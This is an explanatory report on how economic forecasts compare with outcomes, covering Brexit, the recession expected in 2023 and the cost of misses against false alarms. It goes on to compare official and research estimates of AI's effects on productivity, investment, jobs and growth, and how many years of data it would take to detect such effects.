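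Recent evidence mostly supports the 2016 forecasts that Brexit would reduce GDP in the long run. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, estimate that by 2025 leaving had reduced GDP by 6 to 8 per cent and productivity by 3 to 4 per cent. They get the higher GDP figure by comparing Britain's growth with that of 33 other advanced economies, and the lower one by comparing British firms that had close ties to the EU before the vote with firms that did not. The losses built up gradually. Economists in 2016 forecast an average long-run loss of about 4 per cent, which was close to the estimated effect after five years but too small after nine.

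Both methods have weaknesses. The comparison with other countries covers the pandemic, which affected each country differently, and one of its five versions gives the fast-growing United States 61 per cent of the weight. The comparison of firms found lower total factor productivity in those with EU ties, but no significant effect on their sales or labour productivity.

Other estimates also find a loss, but a smaller one. Deutsche Bank puts the loss of output at about 4 per cent and the insurer Allianz at 2 to 4 per cent, according to Newswav's *A decade after Brexit, Britain weighs costs and gains* (2026). The OBR expects productivity to be 4 per cent lower in the long run. Jessop (2025), in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, argues that the estimate of 6 to 8 per cent relies too heavily on prior assumptions and that trade has held up better than the OBR feared.

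### The argument about experts

Leave campaigners called the Treasury's analysis "Project Fear", and when no recession came, they had an argument against economists in general. *Making Astrology Look Respectable* (2021) says both Treasury reports were grossly exaggerated. In January 2017 Andy Haldane, the Bank of England's chief economist, said forecasting was in crisis and described a "Michael Fish moment", a reference to a television weather forecaster who dismissed reports of a hurricane. Haldane was talking about the failure to warn of the 2008 crisis, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of England's Haldane admits crisis in economic forecasting* (2017).

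Chadha replied to the critics that the 2016 forecasts had been broadly right. That is a fair description of the OECD and NIESR forecasts, but not of the Treasury's short-term scenarios. Bean reviewed those scenarios in 2016 and called their estimates reasonable. Politis' *Ten Years On, Brexit Has Left Britain Poorer and More Divided* (2026) reports that Bean later thought Osborne had overstated the short-term danger, but that the long-term assessment had proved accurate.

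### The recession expected in 2023

By late 2022 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England were raising interest rates quickly to bring inflation down. Economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey that October put the average chance of an American recession within a year at 63 per cent, up from 49 per cent in July (National Association of Manufacturers, *Recession May Loom, Economists Say*, 2022). A similar survey by the financial company Bankrate put the chance of a recession in 2023 at 64 per cent, with one respondent certain of it (The Spokesman-Review, 2023).

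In the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022), the panel put the chance of a fall in output at 44 to 49 per cent for each quarter of 2023, about three times the historical frequency. Its central forecast still showed growth in every quarter, and 0.7 per cent for the year.

American output rose in all four quarters. By November 2023 the panel expected growth of 2.4 per cent for the year, according to GlobeSt's *Hard landing, soft landing* (2023), about 1.7 points more than it had forecast a year earlier. One year is too little to show that the panel's probabilities were wrong. If the four quarters were independent, those probabilities implied only an 8 per cent chance that output would not fall in any of them. Bad quarters tend to come together, so the true figure is higher, but it cannot exceed 51 per cent, the chance the panel gave of avoiding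 a fall in the second quarter alone.

In its *Monetary Policy Report* (November 2022), the Bank of England's committee projected that output would fall by 1.5 per cent in 2023 and 1 per cent in 2024, and that unemployment would rise from 3.5 to almost 6.5 per cent by the end of 2025. The Resolution Foundation calculated in *The art of expectations management* (2022) that this meant eight consecutive quarters of falling output, the longest recession on record.

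Three months later the committee expected a much shallower fall. The first official estimates for 2023 showed growth of 0.1 per cent over the year, with small falls in the last two quarters. Those two falls met the common definition of a recession, but it was far milder than the one the Bank had projected.

### Why the 2023 forecasts were too gloomy

Assumptions about interest rates explain little of the Bank's error. Its forecast used a path taken from financial markets, in which its rate rose from 3 per cent to a peak of about 5.25 per cent. Most of the committee thought the peak would be lower. In an alternative projection with the rate held at 3 per cent, the recession was much milder, although output was still falling at the end of 2023. But the rate did reach 5.25 per cent, as the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2023) for November records, and the recession the Bank had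 forecast did not come.

Its assumption about energy was worse. It used market prices, which implied that gas would cost 356 pence a therm in late 2023, more than 50% higher than a year earlier, but gas prices fell steeply. The forecast already included government help with household bills, so cheaper gas benefited households less than it otherwise would have.

Jobs held up in both countries. The American panel expected unemployment of 4.4 per cent at the end of 2023 and small monthly job losses, but unemployment stayed below 4 per cent and employers kept hiring. The Bank had projected British unemployment of 4.9 per cent, but it was about 4 per cent. The Bank had heard from businesses that many were reluctant to lay off staff, and it listed this as a reason the job market might stay strong. American households could also draw on savings from the pandemic.

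Forecasters may also have relied too much on history. The last time the Federal Reserve fought such high inflation, in the early 1980s, it caused a recession. Many economists watch the yield curve, which compares long-term and short-term interest rates on government debt. Short-term rates are usually lower, but they rose above long-term ones before each of the seven American recessions since 1973, and did so again in 2022.

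Investors accept a lower long-term rate when they expect short-term rates to fall. This usually means they expect a recession, but they may only expect inflation to come down. Suppose the short-term rate is 4.5 per cent and investors expect it to average 3.5 per cent over ten years as inflation returns to normal. The ten-year rate will then be about 3.5 per cent, below the short-term rate, even if nobody expects a recession. The surveys record forecasters' probabilities but not their reasons, so it is hard to know how much this signal influenced them.

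A few people doubted the consensus at the time. Yardeni QuickTakes' *The most widely anticipated recession ever* (2022) predicted a slowdown instead.

### Can a warning prevent a recession?

Forecasters sometimes defend a false alarm by arguing that their warning led officials to act in time. This defense holds only if the warning prompted officials to act and their action prevented the recession. Minutes of the officials' meetings can help establish the first point. To test the second, forecasters can rerun the original model with the policies that officials adopted. If it still forecasts a recession, those policies did not prevent it, at least according to that model.

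The argument that policy prevented the forecast recessions is weak in both cases. In 2016 the Bank of England had prepared for trouble before the Brexit referendum, but its August forecast suggests it did not expect its measures to produce the growth that followed. In 2023 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England kept raising interest rates, which is the opposite of what they would do to prevent a recession.

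Comparing many forecasts would be better than arguing over two, but officials usually act most forcefully when the outlook is worst, so countries that responded to a warning could do worse than those that did not, even if the response helped.

### Counting misses and false alarms together

According to VoxEU, forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the preceding year. In September 2009 they predicted that eight countries would be in recession in 2010, but five of them were not. Forecasters may have become more willing to predict recessions after missing so many, or they may have expected the slump to last, but eight forecasts are too few to tell.

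A forecaster who becomes more willing to predict recessions will miss fewer and raise more false alarms, even without learning anything new. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster covers 100 years, 12 of them with recessions, and puts the chance of recession at 60 per cent in 5 of the years, 20 per cent in 15, 10 per cent in 30 and 6 per cent in 50. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, so each group contains three recessions. The forecaster still has to decide how high the probability must be before announcing a recession.

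| Announce a recession when the chance is | Recessions caught | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| At least 60 per cent | 3 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 47 |
| At least 20 per cent | 6 | 6 | 14 | 20 | 44 |
| At least 10 per cent | 9 | 3 | 41 | 44 | 56 |
| Always | 12 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 88 |

A false alarm costs 1 throughout.

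The forecaster has the same information in every row, but lowering the threshold from 60 to 20 per cent cuts the misses from 9 to 6 and raises the false alarms from 2 to 14. Counting only one type of error would favour a forecaster who predicts a recession every year (no misses) or one who never does (no false alarms).

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the rule, in which *t* is the probability above which it pays to act:

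cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

If a miss does five times as much damage as a false alarm, *t* is one-sixth, or about 17 per cent, which is why the 20 per cent threshold has the lowest total in the last column. By the same rule, when the American panel put the chance of falling output next quarter at 47 per cent, a company was right to prepare if it trusted the figure and would lose more from an unexpected recession than from needless precautions.

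Forecasters can reduce both missed recessions and false alarms only with better information. The first data from a recession year help the consensus catch many more recessions, with only a few more false alarms.

Looking only at past recessions can encourage false alarms. In late 2022 BNP Paribas calculated that 89 per cent of the American panel's forecasts made a year ahead for recession quarters had been too optimistic, and treated this as a further reason to worry about growth. But the figure covers only quarters when a recession occurred, so it was no help in judging whether one was coming.

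## What official forecasters now project for AI

Official forecasters now have to estimate how much AI will raise growth, although it has barely affected the productivity statistics so far. CBO and the OBR both include AI in their central forecasts and expect it to add about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Researchers at other institutions have published figures as high as 1.3 points, and some economists think growth could become several times faster.

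### The projections side by side

The table gives the estimated effect of AI in percentage points a year.

| Source | Measure | Period | Effect of AI | Type of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | US productivity | 2026–36 | 0.1 | Central forecast |
| OBR, November 2025 | UK productivity | By 2030 | About 0.2 | Central forecast |
| IMF, January 2026 | World GDP | Medium term | 0.1 to 0.8 | Optimistic scenario |
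| OECD researchers, 2025 | US and UK labour productivity | Ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 | Research estimate |
| Bergeaud, for an ECB conference, 2024 | Euro area total factor productivity | Ten years | About 0.3 | Research estimate |

In its budget outlook, the CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth. AEI, an American think tank, reports the boost as 0.1 percentage points a year. That would make output 1 per cent higher in 2036 than it would be without AI, according to Fortune (2026). At the economy's current size of about $32 trillion, 1 per cent is about $320 billion a year.

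Even with AI, CBO does not forecast unusually fast growth, because the labour force is growing slowly. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) shows growth of 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036, compared with 3.0 per cent in the White House's projection. CBO estimates a chance of about two in three that GDP growth, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent a year until 2036. The AI effect is one twenty-fourth of the width of that range, so even tripling it would leave the forecast well inside the range.

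The OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025) explains the productivity forecast it lowered in November 2025. Press reports put AI's contribution at about 0.2 percentage points by 2030, and at up to 0.8 points over the coming decade if AI does much better than the OBR expects. If the reports are right, only about 0.8 points of the 1.0 per cent productivity growth in the central forecast come from everything other than AI. The OBR left its judgement about underlying productivity unchanged in October 2026.

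The IMF has treated AI mainly as both an upside and a downside risk to its forecast. In January 2026 its economists estimated that rapid adoption could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term, and that a moderate fall in technology shares, with weaker investment, could reduce world growth by about 0.4 points in 2026. By April the IMF was describing a possible "higher growth path" based on productivity gains from AI, but its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that the macroeconomic data did not yet show any effect from AI adoption, as Lokmat Times' *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026) reports.

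OECD researchers expect larger gains in the United States and Britain than in most other large economies, because finance, software and other knowledge-intensive services make up more of their output. The estimates for some other G7 countries are up to half as large. Antonin Bergeaud, a French economist, produced the euro area estimate for the European Central Bank's annual research conference, so it is not part of the bank's own forecast.

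The World Bank (2026) published an illustrative scenario in June 2026 in which AI significantly changes the path of world growth. The Bank describes AI as a possible way out of a long slowdown in potential growth, but warns that countries without the necessary electricity, internet access and institutions could fall behind.

These figures differ in what they measure as well as in size. A gain in total factor productivity leads to a larger gain in labour productivity, because firms usually invest more when their capital becomes more productive. If capital earns 40 per cent of income, the conversion is:

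long-run gain in labour productivity = gain in total factor productivity ÷ (1 − 0.4)

Bergeaud's 0.3 points therefore correspond to about 0.5 points of labour productivity, which is within the OECD's range for the United States and Britain. CBO's figure is still much lower than either estimate.

### How economists calculate the effect

Many of these estimates come from one formula, which treats the economy as a collection of tasks:

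gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × share of their cost saved

Each task counts in proportion to its value in GDP, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a cashier's. The formula rests on Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1 per cent of the economy's costs and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, total productivity rises by about 0.1 per cent.

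Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took his three inputs from earlier research:

- AI can do about 20 per cent of tasks. This comes from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, who judged which tasks a language model, with suitable software, could help a worker finish in half the time.
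- About 23 per cent of those tasks are worth automating within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of building and running a system with the wages it would save.
- The cost of each automated task falls by about 14.4 per cent. Experiments with writers and customer service staff suggested that AI saved about 27 per cent of labour costs, and labour made up a little over half of the cost of the tasks concerned.

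Multiplying the first two gives 4.6 per cent of tasks, and multiplying that by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought this might be too high because the experiments covered tasks with clear measures of success, and AI would later have to deal with harder ones. He therefore also gave a lower estimate of 0.53 per cent.

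A gain of 0.66 per cent raises labour productivity by about 1.1 per cent once firms have invested in response. CBO's estimate of a 1 per cent rise in output by 2036 is almost the same.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, two French economists, used the same formula in 2024 but interpreted the research on its inputs differently. They estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. The median is about ten times the low end, which is Acemoglu's result.

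The next table shows how easily the formula produces a tenfold gap. The first row uses Acemoglu's inputs. The other rows use round numbers chosen to give a result near Aghion and Bunel's median, though many other combinations would too.

| Inputs | Tasks AI can do | Worth automating | Cost saved | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
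| AI can do twice as many tasks | 40% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| More tasks are worth automating | 20% | 60% | 14.4% | 1.7% | 0.17 |
| AI saves twice as much | 20% | 23% | 28.8% | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| All three changes | 40% | 60% | 28.8% | 6.9% | 0.69 |

Changing any one input raises the result to at most 0.17 points a year. But the inputs are multiplied together, so three moderately more optimistic judgements give a result ten times larger. The inputs are probably linked, because a more capable model can do more tasks and save more on each of them.

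Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without the formula. They assumed that AI would raise productivity growth as much as electricity did in the 1920s or computers did in the late 1990s, which gives 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. This method avoids guessing at individual tasks, but it assumes that AI will match the most successful technologies of the past century.

### Which inputs are out of date

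Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2022 and 2023. The estimate that AI can do 20 per cent of tasks assumes a chatbot that answers one request at a time. Current systems can work through long software projects, use other programs and check their own results, so the share is almost certainly higher now.

The 23 per cent figure is also hard to defend today. It came from computer vision systems that a firm would have to build for a particular job, such as checking ingredients in a bakery. A general-purpose model spreads its development cost over millions of users. The price of a given level of performance has also fallen many-fold since 2023, so a task that was too expensive to automate then may be cheap to automate now.

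The cost saving is harder to judge. An agent that completes a whole task can save far more than a chatbot that helps a person draft something, but workers still spend time checking the results, and savings in an experiment may not appear across a firm. Prices have also climbed for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Board.

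Adoption has grown more slowly than capability. Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, find that use is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The formula gives the total gain over a decade but not its timing. A forecaster could therefore believe that AI can already do far more than Acemoglu assumed and still expect a small effect by 2030.

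CBO finished its forecast in early December 2025, a week after the OBR published its assumption. Both may have been reasonable given the adoption data at the time. But if the formula is the right way to think about AI, the changes in capability and price since 2023 all imply a larger eventual effect than CBO's 0.1 points.

### The investment boom

AI affects GDP through spending on data centres and chips, through later gains in productivity, and through the loss of jobs. Forecasters need different evidence for each, and the effects can arrive years apart.

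AI spending is already visible in the growth figures. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American output grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second. Business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 per cent, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 per cent. Consumer spending also rose at a rate of 3.8 per cent, so AI accounted for only part of the growth.

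Spending on data centres adds less to GDP than its size suggests, because America imports much of the equipment. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $60 billion on imported equipment, investment rises by $100 billion but GDP rises by only $40 billion. Imports of computer chips surged in the third quarter. House building fell, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centres.

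The *US AI Tracker* (2026) from Oxford Economics, a consultancy, estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2025 and forecasts a similar contribution for 2026, equivalent to $200 billion of extra spending. AI spending adds to growth only in years when it rises. If it rises by $200 billion in 2026 and then stays level, it will add nothing to growth in 2027, and if it falls back by $200 billion, it will take about 0.4 points off.

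For this reason, forecasts depend heavily on when the boom slows. The IMF assumes that demand for AI will moderate. CBO projects that growth in business investment will slow until 2029 and pick up again from 2030. Investment can stay very high while its growth slows, so neither view is especially pessimistic, but both mean that one of the main supports for growth in 2026 will weaken within a few years.

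The AI boom can also raise inflation, because data centres compete with other buyers for chips, electricity and copper. American smartphone prices rose in October 2026 at their fastest pace on record, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026), and many members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee have backed further increases in interest rates. CBO had expected the Fed to cut its main rate to 3.4 per cent by the end of the year. Tariffs and fuel prices also pushed inflation up, so the AI boom is not the only reason for that miss.

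### Productivity so far

Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small so far. American productivity growth has picked up recently, but they think the causes probably predate the wide use of generative AI. *Warsh, AI and Lower Policy Rate?*, an analysis by the consultancy Continuum Economics, similarly points to the more intensive use of technology since the pandemic. Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026, said in November that productivity growth had been reasonably strong but had not yet "broken out definitively and structurally to the upside".

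AI could be raising productivity without the effect appearing in the data. If firms producing a tenth of output use AI intensively and have become 5 per cent more productive over two years, the national gain is 0.5 per cent, or 0.25 percentage points a year. Statisticians often revise annual growth by more than that, so economists could not be sure they had seen the gain. If such firms produced half of output, the gain would be five times as large.

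The present data are therefore consistent with two kinds of forecast. In one, AI brings a small gain because firms find few profitable uses for it. In the other, the gain is large but most of it comes after 2028. CBO's projection is closer to the first, since its slides show labour productivity growing more slowly after 2030, when a delayed gain from AI would be arriving.

### Jobs

In 2024 IMF researchers estimated that AI would affect about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and about 60 per cent in advanced economies, where more people work in offices. They expected about half of the affected jobs in advanced economies to benefit because AI would make the workers more productive, while demand for the other half could fall.

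The official central forecasts do not include mass job losses. CBO expects American unemployment to peak at 4.6 per cent in 2026 and fall to 4.2 per cent by 2032. It expects the share of people aged 16 and over who are working or looking for work to fall from 62.5 to 61.9 per cent by 2036, which it attributes entirely to changes in the population, such as ageing. Carollo and colleagues find small and somewhat mixed effects of AI on the job market so far.

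The productivity formula also depends on what happens to workers, because output grows only if the people whose time AI saves produce something else. In Acemoglu's calculation, the labour saving is worth 0.66 per cent of GDP. Since wages make up roughly 60 per cent of GDP, this is about 1.1 per cent of all paid work, or the work of nearly 2 million Americans over ten years. The US economy creates and destroys millions of jobs every month, so it could easily absorb that change.

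Aghion and Bunel's median implies a saving of 6.8 per cent of GDP over ten years, or 11 per cent of all paid work. About 18 million Americans would need new tasks or new jobs. If half of them found none, roughly half of the projected output gain would be lost, at least for a time. A forecaster who predicts a large productivity gain while holding unemployment at 4.2 per cent therefore also predicts a very smooth adjustment.

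Job losses could reduce spending too. Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's Board of Governors, expects AI to bring gains in the long run but disrupt the job market in the short run (Barr 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). He thinks gradual adoption is most likely, but also considers a scenario in which rapid adoption causes large-scale job losses. The consultancy Continuum Economics thinks such losses could lead to a recession and a sharp fall in share prices.

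Each effect also has a different implication for interest rates. Continuum Economics attributes to Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, the idea that AI could move the neutral interest rate in both directions. The neutral rate is the rate that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. Investment in AI could raise it first by adding to demand for borrowed money, and then productivity gains and job losses could lower it. CBO expects faster productivity growth to push interest rates up, because new investment becomes more profitable. So forecasters who agree about AI's total effect on output could still disagree about whether interest rates will rise or fall.

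### The Federal Reserve's scenarios

In his opening remarks at a conference on productivity and jobs in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh announced that the Board's staff had begun using simplified models to work out how AI might affect the economy (Warsh 2026, *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh*). He called the results "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and thought the most accurate scenario was probably one the staff had not drawn, according to Pringle (2026), *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*.

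| Scenario | Output | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners of capital share the gains | Growth stays above its long-run average | Close to full employment |
| AI replaces workers | Growth is above its long-run average | Unemployment rises above its full-employment level |
| AI disappoints | Share prices fall and the economy slows, then recovers without the productivity gains | A more marked rise in unemployment |

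AI succeeds in the first two scenarios, which differ in whether displaced workers find other jobs. Warsh blamed the unemployment in the second on both automation and friction in the labour market (Stan, 2026, *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*). For example, a worker who loses an accounting job may need to retrain or move before taking one in nursing, even if hospitals are short of staff.

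The third scenario starts from the investment boom. Companies have built data centres, and investors have bought shares, because they expect high profits. If those profits start to look unlikely, companies cut their investment and shareholders spend less because they feel poorer. This could happen even if AI is useful, if it is less profitable than investors assumed.

None of the three scenarios resembles CBO's central forecast, in which AI helps a little and the job market stays steady. They differ because the Fed's staff are preparing for outcomes that would require a different interest rate, while CBO needs one path on which to base a budget. Warsh gave no growth rates or probabilities for the scenarios, so nobody will be able to score them as forecasts later.

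He also left out inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data centres for rising prices (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). A useful fourth scenario would combine strong AI investment with inflation high enough to make the Fed raise interest rates sharply, which could end the boom before the productivity gains arrive.

Other Fed officials have used scenarios in the same way. In a March 2026 speech, Philadelphia Fed president Anna Paulson set out three possible paths for productivity and asked whether economists' forecasts reflected so wide a range (Paulson 2026).

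The conference is part of the work of a task force Warsh created to study AI and other new technologies. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) page names its leaders as Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive. All three know the technology well, but they also work for companies that develop AI or invest in it, so the Fed will need other advisers to examine the case that AI might disappoint.

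### The case for much faster growth

The formula behind most estimates works best for small changes. If AI could do most tasks, its economic effect would depend on how the economy combines those tasks.

Suppose that the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and that AI does some of them for nothing. Workers then move to the tasks that remain. If AI takes over a share *s* of all work:

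output compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

| Share of work AI does for nothing | Output compared with before | Growth from AI if it takes ten years, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| 20 per cent | 1.25 | 2.3 |
| 60 per cent | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 25.9 |

The first row shows why Acemoglu's estimate is small. Even if AI did his 4.6 per cent of tasks for free, output would be less than 5 per cent higher after a decade. The last two rows show why others expect a transformation. They also depend on every displaced worker finding work in the remaining tasks, which becomes much less plausible as fewer tasks remain. Automating the same 60 per cent of tasks over 30 years would add 3.1 per cent a year to output.

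Faster research could raise growth further. Warsh argued that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and so keep growth well above its long-run average. He called the present "a hinge point in history" at the Jackson Hole conference in August 2026, in remarks published by the Federal Reserve.

Economists who study growth often assume that new ideas become harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing to sustain steady productivity growth. Suppose that effective research effort has grown by 4 per cent a year and total factor productivity by 1 per cent. If that ratio holds and AI researchers increase effective effort by 20 per cent a year, productivity will grow by 5 per cent a year. By comparison, CBO projects that AI will add a total of 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

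Machines that can replace workers would also remove a limit on investment. A factory that buys more machines without hiring gets less from each extra machine, which is why investment alone cannot keep growth high for long. If AI can both design and operate the machines, the factory can add more of them without running short of labour.

Bottlenecks are the main objection. A drug still needs clinical trials, a factory needs a building permit and a power supply, and people may prefer a human teacher or judge. If AI made half of a ten-year research project instant, the project would still take five years. In a 2023 review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu concluded that growth about ten times faster than in today's richest economies was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was not justified.

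The 2026 productivity figures cannot settle this argument, because both sides expect bottlenecks to hold back growth at first. It is more useful to look at whether AI shortens whole projects, such as taking a drug from discovery to approval, or only the steps that involve reading and writing.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

In a study published in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters how AI would affect the economy. Their median forecast was that the American economy would grow about 2.5 per cent a year, compared with CBO's 1.8 per cent. All the groups expected AI to become much more capable by 2030, but most did not expect growth to move far from its historical average.

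The researchers also asked the economists to forecast what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and overtook people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists forecast faster growth, though still within the range of past American decades, and expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 to about 55 per cent by 2050. CBO projects 61.9 per cent for 2036.

Respondents disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. News of faster AI progress would therefore not bring their growth forecasts together. An economist who expects permits, trials and customers' preferences to limit the gains can accept every claim about a new model and still forecast growth of 2 per cent.

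Surveys like this improve on CBO's single figure by recording how widely informed people disagree. But respondents have no past example of an economy where machines can do most mental work, so their agreement around 2.5 per cent may reflect the long-run average more than any knowledge about AI.

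## How far the past record applies to AI projections

CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while researchers at the OECD estimate as much as 1.3 points for the United States. Past forecast errors show how large either effect would be compared with other sources of error in a forecast. Past productivity data suggest roughly how many years it will take to tell which estimate was closer.

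### The error band around the current forecast

Since 1976 CBO's five-year growth forecasts have had a root mean square error of 1.2 percentage points. If the errors average zero and roughly follow a bell curve, actual growth falls within 1.2 points of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. In February 2023 CBO forecast average growth of 1.9 per cent over five years, and on that basis gave a two-thirds chance that growth would be between 0.6 and 3.1 per cent.

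The same calculation works for the current forecast. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects growth of 2.2 per cent in 2026 and 1.8 per cent in each of the next four years, an average of 1.9 per cent. Allowing for the typical error of about 1.2 percentage points in either direction gives a band from about 0.7 to 3.1 per cent. The AI effect is about 0.1 points, a twelfth of the typical error. Without it, the band would run from about 0.6 to 3.0 per cent.

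An error of 1.2 points a year leaves GDP about 6 per cent away from the forecast after five years, or roughly $1.9 trillion a year in an economy of $32 trillion. CBO expects AI to add about 0.5 per cent to GDP over the same period, or $160 billion a year. Replacing that estimate with the OECD researchers' highest figure would raise average growth to 3.1 per cent, at the top edge of the band. CBO's growth forecasts have missed by at least 1.2 points a year about a third of the time, so even a large AI effect would produce an error similar in size to past ones.

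The forecasts behind the band cover 1976 to 2022, which is only nine separate five-year periods. The band combines errors about productivity with errors from recessions, oil prices and policy changes, so it reflects uncertainty about growth rather than about AI. CBO warns that forecasters have changed their methods over the years, which makes past errors a poorer guide to future ones.

Small differences in productivity growth still matter to the budget because they build up. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses CBO's published figures to put the effect of a 0.1-point change in annual growth at about $300 billion in federal borrowing over ten years. At that rate, an AI effect of 1.3 points a year would change borrowing by nearly $4 trillion.

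### How long a change takes to show

Productivity growth jumps around from year to year, so a few good years can be luck. Suppose it varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and that economists know the old trend exactly. The average of several years then has a standard error of 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of years. By the usual convention, a change is visible when it is twice the standard error. For a change in trend of size *d*:

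years needed = (2 × 1.5 ÷ *d*)²

However, economists do not know the old trend exactly. An estimate based on the previous 20 years has its own error, which the last column of the table allows for.

| Change in trend, points a year | Similar in size to | Years needed if the old trend is known | Years needed if it is estimated from 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | The American acceleration of the late 1990s | 4 | 5 |
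| 1.3 | The OECD researchers' highest AI estimate | 5 | 7 |
| 1.0 | | 9 | 16 |
| 0.5 | Bergeaud's euro area estimate, as labour productivity | 36 | Never |
| 0.1 | CBO's AI effect | 900 | Never |

"Never" appears because the 20-year average used as the baseline is uncertain by about 0.67 points at two standard errors, so no amount of new data is enough to detect a smaller change.

The assumed variation of 1.5 points agrees with official data. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) found that the standard deviation of yearly American growth from 1948 to 2003 was about equal to the size of the breaks of the 1970s and 1990s, when trend growth moved between roughly 1.5 and 3 per cent. That figure includes the breaks, so the variation around each trend was probably a little smaller. If the variation is 1.3 points instead of 1.5, the formula gives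 3 years for a change of 1.5 points, 27 years for 0.5 and 676 for 0.1.

Most of the other simplifications make the estimated number of years too low. The formula assumes that the trend changes all at once, whereas gains from AI would probably build up gradually. It also treats each year as independent, although weak years tend to cluster. After the estimated number of years, the chance of seeing the change is about half, because random variation can raise or lower the average. Reaching an 80 per cent chance takes about twice as long.

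Data revisions, which at first hid the acceleration of the 1990s, cause further delay.

Forecasters can start to adjust before the evidence passes a statistical test. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule closely matched what economists published in the 1970s and 1990s:

new estimate of the trend = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

If productivity growth rose permanently by one point, a forecaster using this rule would have raised the estimate by 0.46 points after five years and 0.7 points after ten. A weight of 0.22, the highest that Edge and colleagues tried, would halve the delay but also make the forecast react about twice as strongly to each year's noise.

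### What the data show now

American labour productivity grew by about 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by about 2.4 per cent a year since 2022, according to CSIS. On the assumptions above, a rise of 1.1 points over three years is about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a rise that large about one time in ten.

Economists disagreed about productivity growth in 2025. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated it at about 1.9 per cent, while the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson put it at roughly 2.7 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson thinks firms are starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI, but adds that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

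The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model in which the economy switches between a high-growth and a low-growth state. On data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 per cent chance that the economy is in the high-growth state based on labour productivity, but only 21 per cent based on total factor productivity. The paper also runs the model on data ending in 1997. Both probabilities were rising then too, the one based on labour productivity was again higher, and neither was conclusive.

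They take this as a reason for cautious optimism. CSIS disputes the comparison with the late 1990s. Between 1995 and 2000, output growth rose from a norm of 3 per cent a year to about 5 per cent. Since 2022, output has grown at about its earlier pace while firms have added far fewer hours of work, a pattern closer to the recovery after 2009. CSIS argues that firms kept too many workers during the pandemic and have since reduced the excess, which would raise output per hour once without changing its trend.

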